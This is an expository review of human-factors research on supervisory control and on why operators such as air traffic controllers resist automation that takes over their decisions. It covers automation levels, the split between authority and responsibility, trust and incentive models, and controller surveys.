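# Why operators resist handing decisions to computers in supervisory control, and what follows for decision support

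## Supervisory control and who holds the decision

In supervisory control, a computer controls a process while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots in cruise work this way, as do operators in power stations, chemical plants and air defence units. Many of these systems also include decision support, a tool that helps the person decide by organising information, listing options or recommending an action. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have long reported that operators resist automation that takes over their decisions, and that some reject decision aids altogether. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what counts as taking over a decision.

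In air traffic control, for example, two aircraft may be flying at the same altitude on crossing tracks, eight minutes from passing closer together than the rules allow. A controller on the ground must make sure that one of them turns, climbs, descends or changes speed. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) reported that computers already did most of the work of sensing and displaying aircraft positions, while controllers still did most of the work of resolving conflicts. It traced the pressure to automate further to three sources: the need for safety and efficiency, the mere availability of the technology, and the wish to support the controller.

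### The supervisor's job

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with the workplace. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compared the operator with a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves the details to them and gets summaries back. Their workshop report, which followed up a 1983 National Research Council chapter, defines the term both strictly and broadly. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by sensing what is happening, acting on it and correcting itself, with only blanket authorisation from the person in charge, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. The broad sense also includes a computer that digests data into a display, or that turns an operator's command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. A screen that warns of converging aircraft, like much decision support,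 is supervisory control only in the broad sense.

Under either definition, the person does five things, which Sheridan and Hennessy arrange in a cycle: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene, and learn from what happened. The intervention can be trivial. In their simplest case, a lift operator presses the door-open button because a passenger is about to step in. Across settings, the work becomes intermittent and mostly mental. A person can have little to do for long periods and still be fully responsible for what the machine does during them.

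In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe the same shift in air defence. Crews went from operating a weapon against one threat at a time to managing a pool of resources while computers handle much of the engagement. They warn that in many such settings nobody understands well what the supervisory role involves or how to train people for it.

### Authority, responsibility and control

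In manual work, one person usually has decision authority, responsibility and control, but in supervisory control these can be divided among different parties. Decision authority is the power to settle which action the system takes. Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome. Control is the hands-on running of the process. When the controller picks a left turn for the first aircraft, the controller has the authority and answers for the separation between the two aircraft, while the pilot carries out the turn.

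Control moves about most easily. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in separating the sharing of control from the trading of it. A lane-keeping system that adds some torque while the driver steers is sharing control. Pilots who hand navigation to the automation in cruise and take it back for the descent are trading it. Neither need cost them any authority, since they choose when the autopilot comes on and can switch it off. (Inagaki, like many engineers, also calls whichever agent is performing a function "responsible" for it. That is a looser sense of the word, and it hides the case in which one party performs and another has to answer.)

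Authority is also different from autonomy, which is a machine's capacity to run for long periods without further input. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) applies the term "authority" in automation only to functions that the operator cannot override. Its example is the software that keeps an airliner within safe limits of flight. On the Airbus A320, the crew can override this protection only by turning off certain flight control computers. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have the same general kind of automation, but their limits are soft, meaning the crew can exceed them.

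### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the standard scale for describing how much a computer does, which runs from fully manual to fully automatic. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Most later authors print a condensed version, and the table below follows Inagaki's. The last column is an interpretation and is not part of the scale.

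| Level | What the computer does | Who settles the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Operator |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Operator |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Operator, among those left |
| 4 | Recommends one action | Operator |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the operator approves | Operator |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time | Computer, if no veto comes |
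| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Computer |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it so decides | Computer |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | Computer |

The decision formally passes from the operator to the computer across levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5, which aviation researchers call management by consent, the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At level 6, management by exception, the computer carries out its proposal unless the operator vetoes it in time. At level 7, the operator learns of the decision but cannot influence it, as the National Research Council noted in 1997.

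Level 3 already limits the operator's choice, though. If the computer drops the climb from the list because it rates the turns higher, a controller who would have chosen the climb may never consider it. The National Research Council's 1998 panel measured automation of decisions by how far the system constrains the operator's choices. By that measure, the operator gradually loses authority well before any machine acts by itself.

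Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the 1978 scale was a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the original paper was never meant to provide any. The scale also leaves out responsibility, so two systems can be at the same level while different people answer for what goes wrong.

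### Four stages of a task

A single number does not easily describe the automation of a job with several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For the two aircraft, radar finds the positions, a program projects the tracks forward and detects the conflict, a person or a program selects a left turn, and an instruction goes to the cockpit.

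The decision passes to the computer when the third stage is automated. Automating the fourth can leave the decision with the person. A controller who selects the left turn and then clicks a button to transmit it still makes the choice; only the transmission is automated. A computer can also work out the action and leave a person to carry it out. When another aircraft gets dangerously near, an airliner's traffic alert and collision avoidance system works out an escape manoeuvre and issues an advisory to climb or descend. Inagaki puts the system at level 4, because it cannot fly the manoeuvre itself and the pilots may disregard an advisory that they are sure is wrong.

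The first two stages are mostly harmless, but filtering can settle a matter before the operator hears of it. Inagaki's example is an engine fire during take-off. Even if the sensors have detected the fire, the bell does not ring until the aircraft has reached a certain height, such as 400 feet, or a certain time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since it reached the speed at which the crew commits to take-off. There are good reasons for this delay, but it means that a designer chose, years earlier, which decisions the crew could make in those seconds.

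Researchers dispute how well such models describe people at work. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that models of types and levels of automation may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information. It is safest to use the levels and stages only to describe where a design puts a decision, since they don't predict how an operator will feel about that placement.

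### The two aircraft under five arrangements

Suppose the rules make the controller answerable for separation throughout, and suppose that only the tool changes.

With a conflict display, the computer marks the two aircraft in red and shows where and when they will be closest, but it doesn't propose a solution. The controller chooses the left turn and radios it to the pilot, who flies it. The controller is responsible for the result. Stages one and two are heavily automated, but the choice of action is at level 1.

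When the tool lists options, it is at level 2 or 3. The screen might offer a left turn for the first aircraft, a right turn for the second, and a descent for either. The controller still decides, gives the instruction and answers for it, although the tool does part of the choosing. If the tool recommends a single heading change, it has reached level 4, and human factors researchers call that recommendation an advisory. An undated article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, describes decision support at levels 2 to 5 as starting to appear on controllers' workstations.

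Under management by consent, the computer proposes the left turn and, once the controller presses "accept", also sends the instruction to the aircraft. The controller decides and answers for the outcome, and the pilot flies the turn. One worry is that pressing "accept" takes very little effort or thought. The National Research Council's panel therefore advised in 1998 that when a system narrows the choice to a few actions, and especially to one, a person should carry out the action by hand or by voice, because this encourages them to review it first.

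Under management by exception, the computer announces that it will turn the first aircraft left in thirty seconds and does so unless the controller objects. If the controller has looked at the plan and let it run, the controller has arguably decided. If the controller was busy with another aircraft, the computer decided, and the controller is responsible for an instruction that nobody on the ground chose. With unlimited time and attention, the controller would approve or veto the same proposals under management by exception as under management by consent, so the results would be the same. They differ only when the controller does not respond, in which case management by consent leaves two aircraft converging, while management by exception turns one of them, perhaps towards a third.

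Under full automation the computer has the authority: it selects the turn and sends it, and the controller hears about it afterwards or not at all. The pilot may still have a say, because the 1998 panel also recommended that any message from the ground affecting the control of an aircraft should enter the flight computer only if the pilot actively chooses to load it. The controller, however, is still responsible for the turn, despite having no say in it and no advance notice of it. An organisation can fix this by making someone else answerable, such as the operating agency or the manufacturer, but it has to do so deliberately, because automating the task does not by itself move the responsibility.

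One option is to divide the work by flight rather than by task. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues consider delegating particular flights entirely to automation while the controller handles the others. It is then clear who has authority over any one flight, but this becomes less clear when a delegated flight converges with one the controller has kept.

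### Authority on paper and in practice

The definition of supervisory control does not take the final decision away from the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy go further and hold that such a system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. The operator of a level 5 or level 6 system is formally in charge.

The same workshop report gives reasons to doubt how much that is worth. These systems are complex and partly run themselves, so the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in them at once. Even with all the information, the supervisor may be unable to take in and weigh every factor that bears on a decision. Sheridan and Hennessy add that activity at other levels of the system tends to be hidden from the operator. This is efficient in normal operation but makes abnormal situations very hard to understand.

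An operator can have the power to veto a decision but too little time to use it well. In the thirty-second example, a controller who spends twenty seconds talking to another aircraft has ten left to notice the proposal, find the other traffic near the new heading and judge whether the turn is safe. A careful controller might need a minute for that. The collision avoidance system in the cockpit allows even less time. As Inagaki describes it, pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. They can refuse, but they have little basis for doing so unless they already know something that the system doesn't.

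Air defence is an extreme case of supervisory control. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars the Patriot missile system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. They also report that it engaged friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, which they attribute to the system misclassifying what it was tracking. Operators were present in both kinds of case, so their presence alone is poor evidence that a human made the decision.

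This does not mean that the person should always have the last word. Under the human factors principle usually called human-centred automation, the human must remain the final authority, but Inagaki thinks this principle needs testing with mathematical models, simulations and experiments. He cites the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots responded immediately to a ground proximity alert and applied full thrust, but failed to retract the speed brake they had extended. He argues that an automatic mechanism to retract it could have saved the aircraft, since it is hard to imagine a crew wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake together. The mechanism would retract the brake without the pilots' approval, but this would help them do what they had already decided to do.

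### Acceptance, trust and disuse

Resistance, like authority, is an ambiguous term. Acceptance can mean a general willingness to use a system or, in experiments, taking one piece of its advice. A controller may like a conflict tool but reject half its advisories, while another may dislike it but follow nearly all of them because the shift is busy. Reliance means acting on the tool's output in place of an independent judgement, as the second controller does.

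Trust is a belief that affects reliance but is distinct from it. Sheridan and Hennessy divide trust into how predictable and how desirable the consequences of an action are. They also point out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them rather than on how trustworthy it is. An operator who doubts a sound system will spend time checking it, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job unaided and will be more efficient that way.

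Parasuraman and Riley defined the field's terms for the results in a 1997 review. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, either by following it when it is wrong or by failing to check it. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, and it counts as a failure only where the automation would have improved the result. Abuse is imposing automation, as designers or managers, without due regard for how people will perform with it. They observe that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

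*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when real conflicts are rare. Suppose a conflict detector examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, two of which will actually conflict. It catches both and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. That makes about twenty false alarms and two true ones, so about ten in every eleven warnings are wrong. Controllers who start ignoring the detector are reacting to a real problem, and they haven't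 lost any decision to the computer, since they still choose how to respond to a warning.

### The claim in two forms

The claim about operators can mean that those in supervisory roles reject any automated aid or, more weakly, that their resistance rises when the machine takes over the decision. Under the weaker version, a controller who welcomes a conflict display will still object to management by exception.

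The strong version is false if operators willingly use even one kind of aid that they are free to refuse. Controllers have worked with automated radar processing for decades, but it came with the job, so their daily use of it is weak evidence that they accept it. The paper mill episode doesn't favor the strong version, because it fits the weaker one equally well. Lee and See write of some operators and of one kind of machine, a controller that took over running the process.

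The weaker version makes a more definite prediction. If the quality of the advice is held constant, operators should raise few objections up to about level 4, and objections should increase somewhere between there and level 7. Surveys can look for this increase by asking operators the highest level they would accept. Most objections should also concern the third of the four stages. But a step up the scale rarely changes authority alone. Moving from an advisory to full automation for the two aircraft also changes how much the controller knows about the traffic, how much practice the controller gets and how interesting the work is, and each of these changes could produce resistance by itself.

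Even if controllers resist automation where the weaker version predicts, they may have reasons other than protecting their authority. The National Research Council's 1998 panel supported high levels of automation for decisions with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier decisions, it advised going no further than level 4, where the computer suggests a preferred action. The panel was concerned that higher levels would lead to lost vigilance, poorer awareness of the situation, fading skills and weaker teamwork; it did not list controllers' feelings about their authority among its concerns. A controller who accepts advisories but refuses management by exception draws the line in the same place, and may do so for the panel's reasons.

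## Theories of why operators resist

A controller who accepts advisories but refuses management by exception could be protecting authority, a skill, a reputation or the best part of the job. Researchers have proposed all of these explanations, which call for different remedies. For instance, explaining the advice better will not help an operator who is mainly worried about being blamed.

### Responsibility without authority

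In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods examined a type of expert system that engineers were then building to diagnose problems and offer solutions. In his hypothetical case, the user starts the session, the machine requests the data it needs, and it presents a solution, sometimes with a justification. The user then acts on the solution or overrides it. The designers have focused on making the machine usually right, which leaves the user to gather its data and filter out its bad solutions, while still being responsible for the result.

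On paper, the user also has the authority. Woods doubted that this means much in practice, because someone who took no part in reaching the machine's answer can only accept or reject it. He called this a responsibility/authority double-bind and thought people could respond to it in opposite ways. Some will always reject the machine's answers, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to call it unreliable. Others will stop deciding and follow it whatever the circumstances, because the consequences for them of an error made while overriding it would be too serious. People who refer a problem to a human specialist avoid the bind, since they normally hand over the decision and the responsibility together.

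If Woods is right, operators resist when the machine makes the decision but they are held responsible for it. An organisation that took responsibility for the machine's errors should therefore see less resistance, even if the machine got no better. Resistance should also start fairly low on the scale of automation, because the machine Woods describes only recommends. That puts it at level 4, where the operator still formally decides.

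The weakness of the double-bind account is that it treats both constant refusal and constant obedience as signs of the bind, so observing either one confirms little. To predict which will occur, we also need to know whether the organisation punishes operators more heavily for following bad advice or for overriding good advice.

Operators also resist when there is no gap between their responsibility and their authority. Knee and Schryver (1989), in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, defined nine possible operator roles by crossing three degrees of responsibility (none, joint, full) with three degrees of control. A supervisor with full responsibility and no control is in roughly the position Woods describes, and they expected such a person to become passive. They also considered an operator who keeps full responsibility and control and uses the machine only as a consultant.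 They said this arrangement depends heavily on whether operators accept the aid, because operators are sceptical of new aids unless these meet a genuine need and nobody forces them on the staff. This is a general observation, not an experimental result, but it suggests that restoring operators' authority would not remove all the resistance.

### The absent designer

Automation can move authority from the operator to the plant's designer, who may have left the project years ago. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, treated the running of a large plant as a joint effort by the designer, the operating staff and the automatic control system. The designer is not in the control room, but the automatic system and the operators' training both contain decisions the designer has already made.

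Rasmussen and Goodstein's example is planning for major faults. The designer defines typical events, such as a small or a large loss of coolant, and writes instructions for responding to each. During a real fault, the operators diagnose which event they are facing and look up what to do. If they must follow the instructions strictly, the designer has chosen the action without knowing the state of the plant that day, including which equipment is out for maintenance. Rasmussen and Goodstein thought this unreliable and wanted operators to treat the instructions as recommended practice that they could adapt as needed.

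They also pointed out that the form of a message assigns authority and responsibility, regardless of its content. Using the same measurements, a display might either show that pressure is falling in one cooling loop or tell the operator to isolate that loop. An operator who ignores the instruction has disobeyed someone, while one who reads the pressure and decides to wait has made a judgement.

The National Research Council's 1998 panel, drawing on Parasuraman and Riley, described automation as a surrogate for the designer or the manager and gave an accident for each. In Warsaw in 1993, the pilot of an Airbus A320 could not activate the thrust reversers and brakes after landing because a sensor failed to register the aircraft's weight on its wheels. The designers had made these devices depend on the sensor to stop pilots from deploying them in the air. Near Washington, D.C., a subway train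 under automatic speed control ran into a standing train in heavy snow. Managers had just withdrawn the drivers' permission to use manual control intermittently, and the central controller had refused this driver's request to use it. The investigators named the policy and the refusal as a major factor. In both cases the operator wanted to do the right thing, but an earlier decision by someone else prevented it.

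Operators who resist automation may therefore be resisting the judgement of an absent designer, and they should object most when they know something the designer could not have known. But giving authority to the designer doesn't always cause friction. Rasmussen and Goodstein describe plants in which automatic protection handles safety while the operators run production within its limits. Everyone's duties are then clear, and the two researchers expected operators to accept a design more readily when it defines the bounds of their responsibility. Duties become unclear when a designer who doesn't fully trust the protection system asks the operators to watch it and step in if it fails. To judge when to override it, the operators need to know why it works as it does, but they are seldom told. Plant staff who ask a supplier may find that the reasons are recorded only in the minutes of old project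 meetings.

### Supervising a machine that decides better

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) called monitoring an automatic control system "an impossible task" for the operator. The system is installed because it does the job better than the operator, but managers then ask the same operator to monitor whether it is working. If engineers can fully specify the rules for a decision, a computer will apply them faster, to more variables and more exactly than a person can, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable overall. But if the engineers chose a computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, it is hard to see what standard the operator should use to judge them.

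Operators also get worse at controlling a process while they only supervise it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After months of only monitoring, an operator may be inexperienced again and, on taking over, may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy control. Knowledge fades in the same way, as does the sense of what the plant is currently doing, which manual operators build up by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

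An operator who understands this has a reason to switch off automation that works well: to stay able to do its job. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. If this explanation is right, resistance should be strongest among people who once did the work by hand and know what they are losing. Resistance should weaken as they retire, but the underlying problem gets worse because their successors never had the skill.

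However, Bainbridge's argument mostly explains why supervision fails, and a person who cannot judge a machine may defer to it just as easily as refuse it. She cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour, which leads to overreliance. Her argument explains refusal only if operators also care about being able to take over and believe they need practice on the real process to stay able to do so.

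The loss of skill also depends on what the machine does. The National Research Council's panel thought that skill loss was unlikely to make existing air traffic control less safe, because most of the automation there handled data input. If a computer predicted conflicts, controllers might become worse at projecting tracks in their heads but better at resolving conflicts, because they would have better information. The panel was more worried about tools that recommend resolutions. It also described an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy on how to keep people in practice. During a simulated flight, the researchers handed engine monitoring back to participants for ten minutes and then automated it again. Participants detected malfunctions about 66 per cent better than before the manual spell, and the benefit lasted for about 20 minutes. If short spells of manual work preserve enough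 ability, the wish to stay in practice does not justify refusing automation altogether.

### A single answer with hidden reasoning

Suppose a controller would turn the first of two converging aircraft left, but the aid recommends descending the second. The aid may have accounted for winds and traffic in the next sector, or it may be using an incorrect speed. The controller sees the same recommendation either way. The more the aid improves on ordinary practice, the more often its good recommendations will look odd.

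An operator can check the computer's decision by solving the problem independently and comparing the answers, but this takes all the effort that the aid was meant to save. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. Woods quotes an account of integrated circuit design in which the program does nearly all the layout but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to finish the job does not know why the program placed the parts as it did, and must think the problem through from the beginning.

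Bainbridge concluded that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace the disagreement back to where it began. Designers may have commercial reasons not to do this. Woods had heard developers worry that a series of explanations would give competitors enough information to build a similar product.

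If operators resist because the computer's reasoning is hidden, a good explanation should help them accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Studies should measure both, because an explanation that makes operators accept more advice, whether correct or not, has not helped them tell the difference.

However, operators come to accept some automation without following its reasoning. When computers began to hand flights over automatically from one controller's sector to the next, many controllers distrusted the automatic handoffs, but according to the National Research Council they accepted them as they came to appreciate the lighter workload. A controller can see whether a handoff has happened without knowing how the program works. Perhaps operators care less about transparency than about being able to check a result easily, while they can still act on it. Advice on a conflict between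 two aircraft is harder to check. If the aircraft pass safely, the controller learns only that the advice was good enough, and by then it is too late to choose again.

### Losing the valued part of the job

Bainbridge observed that skill is also a major part of a worker's status, both at work and outside it, and that people find it hard to come to terms with a job reduced to monitoring. Some insist on keeping their high pay as the last symbol of their former status. The remaining job is very boring but very responsible, and it gives them no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. Knee and Schryver reproduce a set of rules for dividing work between people and machines that includes giving people some functions for the sake of their self-esteem and sense of control. Psychologists have since studied the wish for control directly, in experiments on the sense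 of agency and on the value people place on control.

If this explanation is right, operators should welcome a machine that does a chore and resist one that does the interesting part of their work, even if both machines are equally reliable and leave them with equal authority. Controllers' acceptance of automatic handoffs fits this explanation if they considered handoffs a chore. To test the idea, researchers need to know which tasks operators find rewarding before the machine arrives, and controllers have described these in surveys and interviews. Without that information, researchers could too easily infer that operators enjoyed a task from the fact that they resisted handing it over.

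The night shift that switched to manual is consistent with this explanation, but also with others. The operators may have been bored, proud of their skill, anxious to stay in practice or doubtful about the automatic controller. The example also comes from a single plant and is described in only one sentence.

In a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, which Bainbridge summarises, operators reported a greater feeling of achievement where the process was highly controllable, the interface was good and the work offered a rich pattern of activities. High controllability also went with less stress and better health, whether the control was manual or came from adequate automatic equipment. These are correlations across different systems, so they don't prove that changing the equipment would change how operators feel. But they suggest that people can get satisfaction from a process that responds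 well to them without doing all of it by hand.

### Trust and self-confidence

In work published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray treated reliance as a comparison between an operator's trust in the automatic controller and their confidence in their own manual control. If the two are on the same scale, the operator uses the automation when trust is higher and works manually when self-confidence is higher. This explains how an expert can refuse a machine they think is quite good, and how a novice can rely on one they think is poor.

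The evidence comes from four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported in Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust and self-confidence as they went along. Faults in the plant affected trust over several trials. In the second experiment, a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The third experiment replicated this result with different faults. Time series models like this one can also use a person's past behaviour to predict their present behaviour, so some of the fit may reflect habit.

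Lee found that operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. In a simplified version of the rule, an operator uses the automation when T + b is greater than S, where T is trust, b is the personal bias and S is self-confidence. Two people with the same trust in the machine and the same self-confidence can therefore make different choices.

In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even one that had no effect on the system's performance. Muir and Moray described trust as developing from faith to dependability to predictability. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), the best predictor of overall trust was dependability, not faith. Operators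 who judge automation by its apparent competence are responding to evidence, although they may give a harmless fault too much weight.

The comparison rule does not easily explain another result from the pasteurisation plant. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents. When disturbances made manual control difficult, very few operators switched to automatic, even when staying with manual control led to a catastrophic failure. Switching took no more keystrokes than giving manual commands, so effort was not the reason. Lee and Moray concluded that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control.

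The rule could still hold if these operators remained confident in themselves while the plant failed, but without ratings from those minutes, the only reason to assume so would be to keep the rule. The result also doesn't establish that operators dislike machines. The same operators did switch from automatic to manual, but only when faults had made automatic control impossible. A fair comparison would make both modes equally worse without disabling either, and would start some operators in each. If people tended to stay in the mode they started in, the bias would be towards carrying on as before.

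### When refusal pays the operator

These explanations mostly concern what operators believe and feel. Incentives alone can also lead operators to refuse, even when they know that the machine is better. In an invented case, the operator errs in 5 per cent of decisions and the aid in 3 per cent. The operator receives a penalty of one unit for their own error, which might be a reprimand or an awkward interview, and a penalty of k units for an error made by following the aid. If the employer believes a professional should have known better than to obey a computer, k will be greater than 1.

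An operator who decides alone expects to lose 0.05 units per decision, and one who follows the aid expects to lose 0.03 × k units. The operator therefore expects to lose less by refusing the aid when k is greater than 5/3, or about 1.67. The figures for 1,000 decisions are as follows.

| | Operator decides alone | Operator follows the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the system | 50 | 30 |
| Cost to the operator if k = 1 | 50 | 30 |
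| Cost to the operator if k = 5/3 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost to the operator if k = 3 | 50 | 90 |

Whatever the value of k, the system makes 20 more errors when the operator refuses to follow the aid. But when k is 3, following the aid would almost double the operator's personal losses, so refusing is rational for the operator, though bad for everyone who depends on the system. Training the operator to appreciate the aid would not help, because the operator already judges it accurately.

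The same arithmetic can also favour obedience. If the employer accepts "the computer told me to" as an excuse, k may be only 1/2. The operator then does better to follow any aid that errs in less than 10 per cent of cases, including many that err more often than the operator does. This partly fills the gap in Woods's account, because the way the organisation assigns blame determines which side of the double-bind people fall on. An operator who errs in 5 per cent of cases but believes the figure is 2 per cent will refuse the aid even when k is 1. Such an operator is again weighing trust in the aid against self-confidence, but the self-confidence is mistaken.

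The example assumes that all errors do equal harm, that error rates are the same for easy and hard cases, and that the operator cares only about the average personal loss. It ignores the time an aid saves, the skill operators lose through disuse, and any pleasure they take in deciding. Most importantly, it assumes that the operator must follow all of the advice or none of it, whereas real operators can check the advice and reject some of it.

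Checking can make the result better or worse than either policy, depending on how well the operator can tell good advice from bad. Suppose the operator checks all 1,000 pieces of advice and corrects half of the aid's 30 errors, leaving 15. Wrongly overruling 1 per cent of the 970 correct answers would add about 10 errors, for a total of 25, which is better than the aid alone. Wrongly overruling 5 per cent would instead add about 49, for a total of 64, which is worse than the operator would have done without the aid.

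### Telling bias from a reasonable response

An operator's rejection rate does not show why the operator rejects advice. Suppose two controllers each receive 100 advisories, 10 of them wrong, and each rejects 30. The first rejects 9 of the wrong ones and 21 of the good ones. The second rejects 3 of the wrong ones and 27 of the good ones, which is 30 per cent of each kind and no better than rejecting at random. A manager who looked only at acceptance rates would judge them equally resistant.

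Signal detection theory, which Woods suggested for this purpose, separates the two cases. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person requires before accepting or rejecting an answer, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. The controller who rejects at random has no sensitivity, which suggests that the tool gives too little information to judge its answers by, or that the controller lacks the time or knowledge to judge them. A better display or explanation should help.

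The other controller can recognise bad advice but sets a strict criterion for accepting any, and so rejects much good advice too. The cause could be a bias against machines, a false belief about how often the aid errs, or a well-founded fear of blame. To tell these apart, an experimenter can show operators the aid's real record and make the penalty for an error the same whether they followed the aid or decided alone. If the criterion relaxes, the operators were responding reasonably to what they knew and what they stood to lose. The experimenter can then present identical advice as coming from either a computer or a competent colleague, with the same record, explanation and consequences. Operators who still demand more of the computer are biased against machines in the proper sense.

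Outside the laboratory, how resistance changes over time gives a rougher indication. When airlines introduced ground proximity warnings and the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, bugs caused an unacceptable number of false alarms. The National Research Council's panel reported that pilots at first trusted both systems less than they should have, and may have ignored some genuine warnings. This distrust should fade once engineers fix the bugs and pilots see enough good warnings to notice the improvement. If it persists among pilots who know the record has improved and would not be blamed for a false alarm, bias becomes a more likely explanation.

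## What operators say in surveys and interviews

Marek Bekier, working with Brett Molesworth and Ann Williamson at the University of New South Wales, asked air traffic controllers in a series of studies how much automation they would accept. He was looking for what he called the tipping point, the level between no automation and full automation at which people are no longer willing to accept it.

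### Where controllers draw the line

For his 2013 doctoral thesis, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier surveyed controllers online about two invented tools that automated some of their decision-making. He reports that acceptance dropped at the point where automation took the decision away from the controller. *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control* (Svensson and Peukert, 2022) describes the published version of this finding, in which few respondents approved of a tool that moved decisions away from the operator, but controllers could agree on tools that organised the information for a decision.

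This fits the weaker claim about operators and counts against the strong claim that they reject any aid. It doesn't show exactly where the threshold lies on the ten-level scale, though. Controllers might tolerate a computer that acts unless they veto it (level 6) but not one that acts and reports afterwards (level 7), even though both take the decision away in some sense.

Bekier also tried to predict which controllers would be more willing than others. Earlier research had linked acceptance to trust and job satisfaction, but in this study these predictors explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in willingness. Knowing them would reduce the typical error in guessing a controller's answer by only about 2 to 4 per cent.

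Trust may still matter a great deal. The percentage describes differences between controllers, while the threshold describes a difference between levels of automation. If 90 controllers in 100 would accept a tool that lists options and only 10 would accept one that decides, most of them accept the first and reject the second, however much they trust automation. Trust did help to predict use in Lee's pasteurisation experiments, but his participants were rating machines they had just operated, whereas Bekier's controllers were judging tools that did not exist.

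Later surveys in other countries also found that controllers prefer automation that assists them to automation that decides for them. *In automation we trust* (Langford, Kille and colleagues, 2022), an online survey of current and former Australian controllers, found lower acceptance of tools that took over the controller's decisions and authority than of tools that assisted. *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control* (Svensson and Rönnberg, 2022) reports a survey in which 113 working controllers in Sweden rated 14 statements about future automation from 1 to 5. They agreed significantly more that automation should only suggest options for them to choose from than that it should make decisions without their involvement. They also cared more about being able to take control from the automation whenever they wanted than about being able to delegate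 control to it.

The Swedish survey included no statement about the middle of the scale, where the computer announces a decision and waits for a veto. In a free-text answer, one controller wanted the automation to suggest decisions and carry out the ones the controller accepted, which is management by consent. Svensson and Rönnberg report that respondents generally seemed comfortable with automation that acts once the controller has approved. A few went much further, including one who wrote that less human involvement leaves less room for human error.

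### The work controllers want to keep

Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, interviewed 20 air traffic controllers to find out what else might explain acceptance. The controllers, 16 of them men, were volunteers with an average of 15.4 years in the job. All worked for one air navigation service provider in central Europe, which the researchers picked partly because its controllers already used a lot of automation. Each interview had six open questions and took about half an hour. Since a controller could give several answers to a question, the researchers counted answers rather than people.

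The controllers gave 39 answers when asked which parts of their daily work motivated them. Nine were radar work, nine were the challenge, and six were detecting and resolving conflicts. They gave 24 answers when asked what they disliked, and the most common was having no traffic (nine answers). Bekier and colleagues concluded that providers would find it easier to automate flight data management, routine coordination and handoffs than conflict resolution, because controllers enjoy resolving conflicts and want machines to take the dull tasks.

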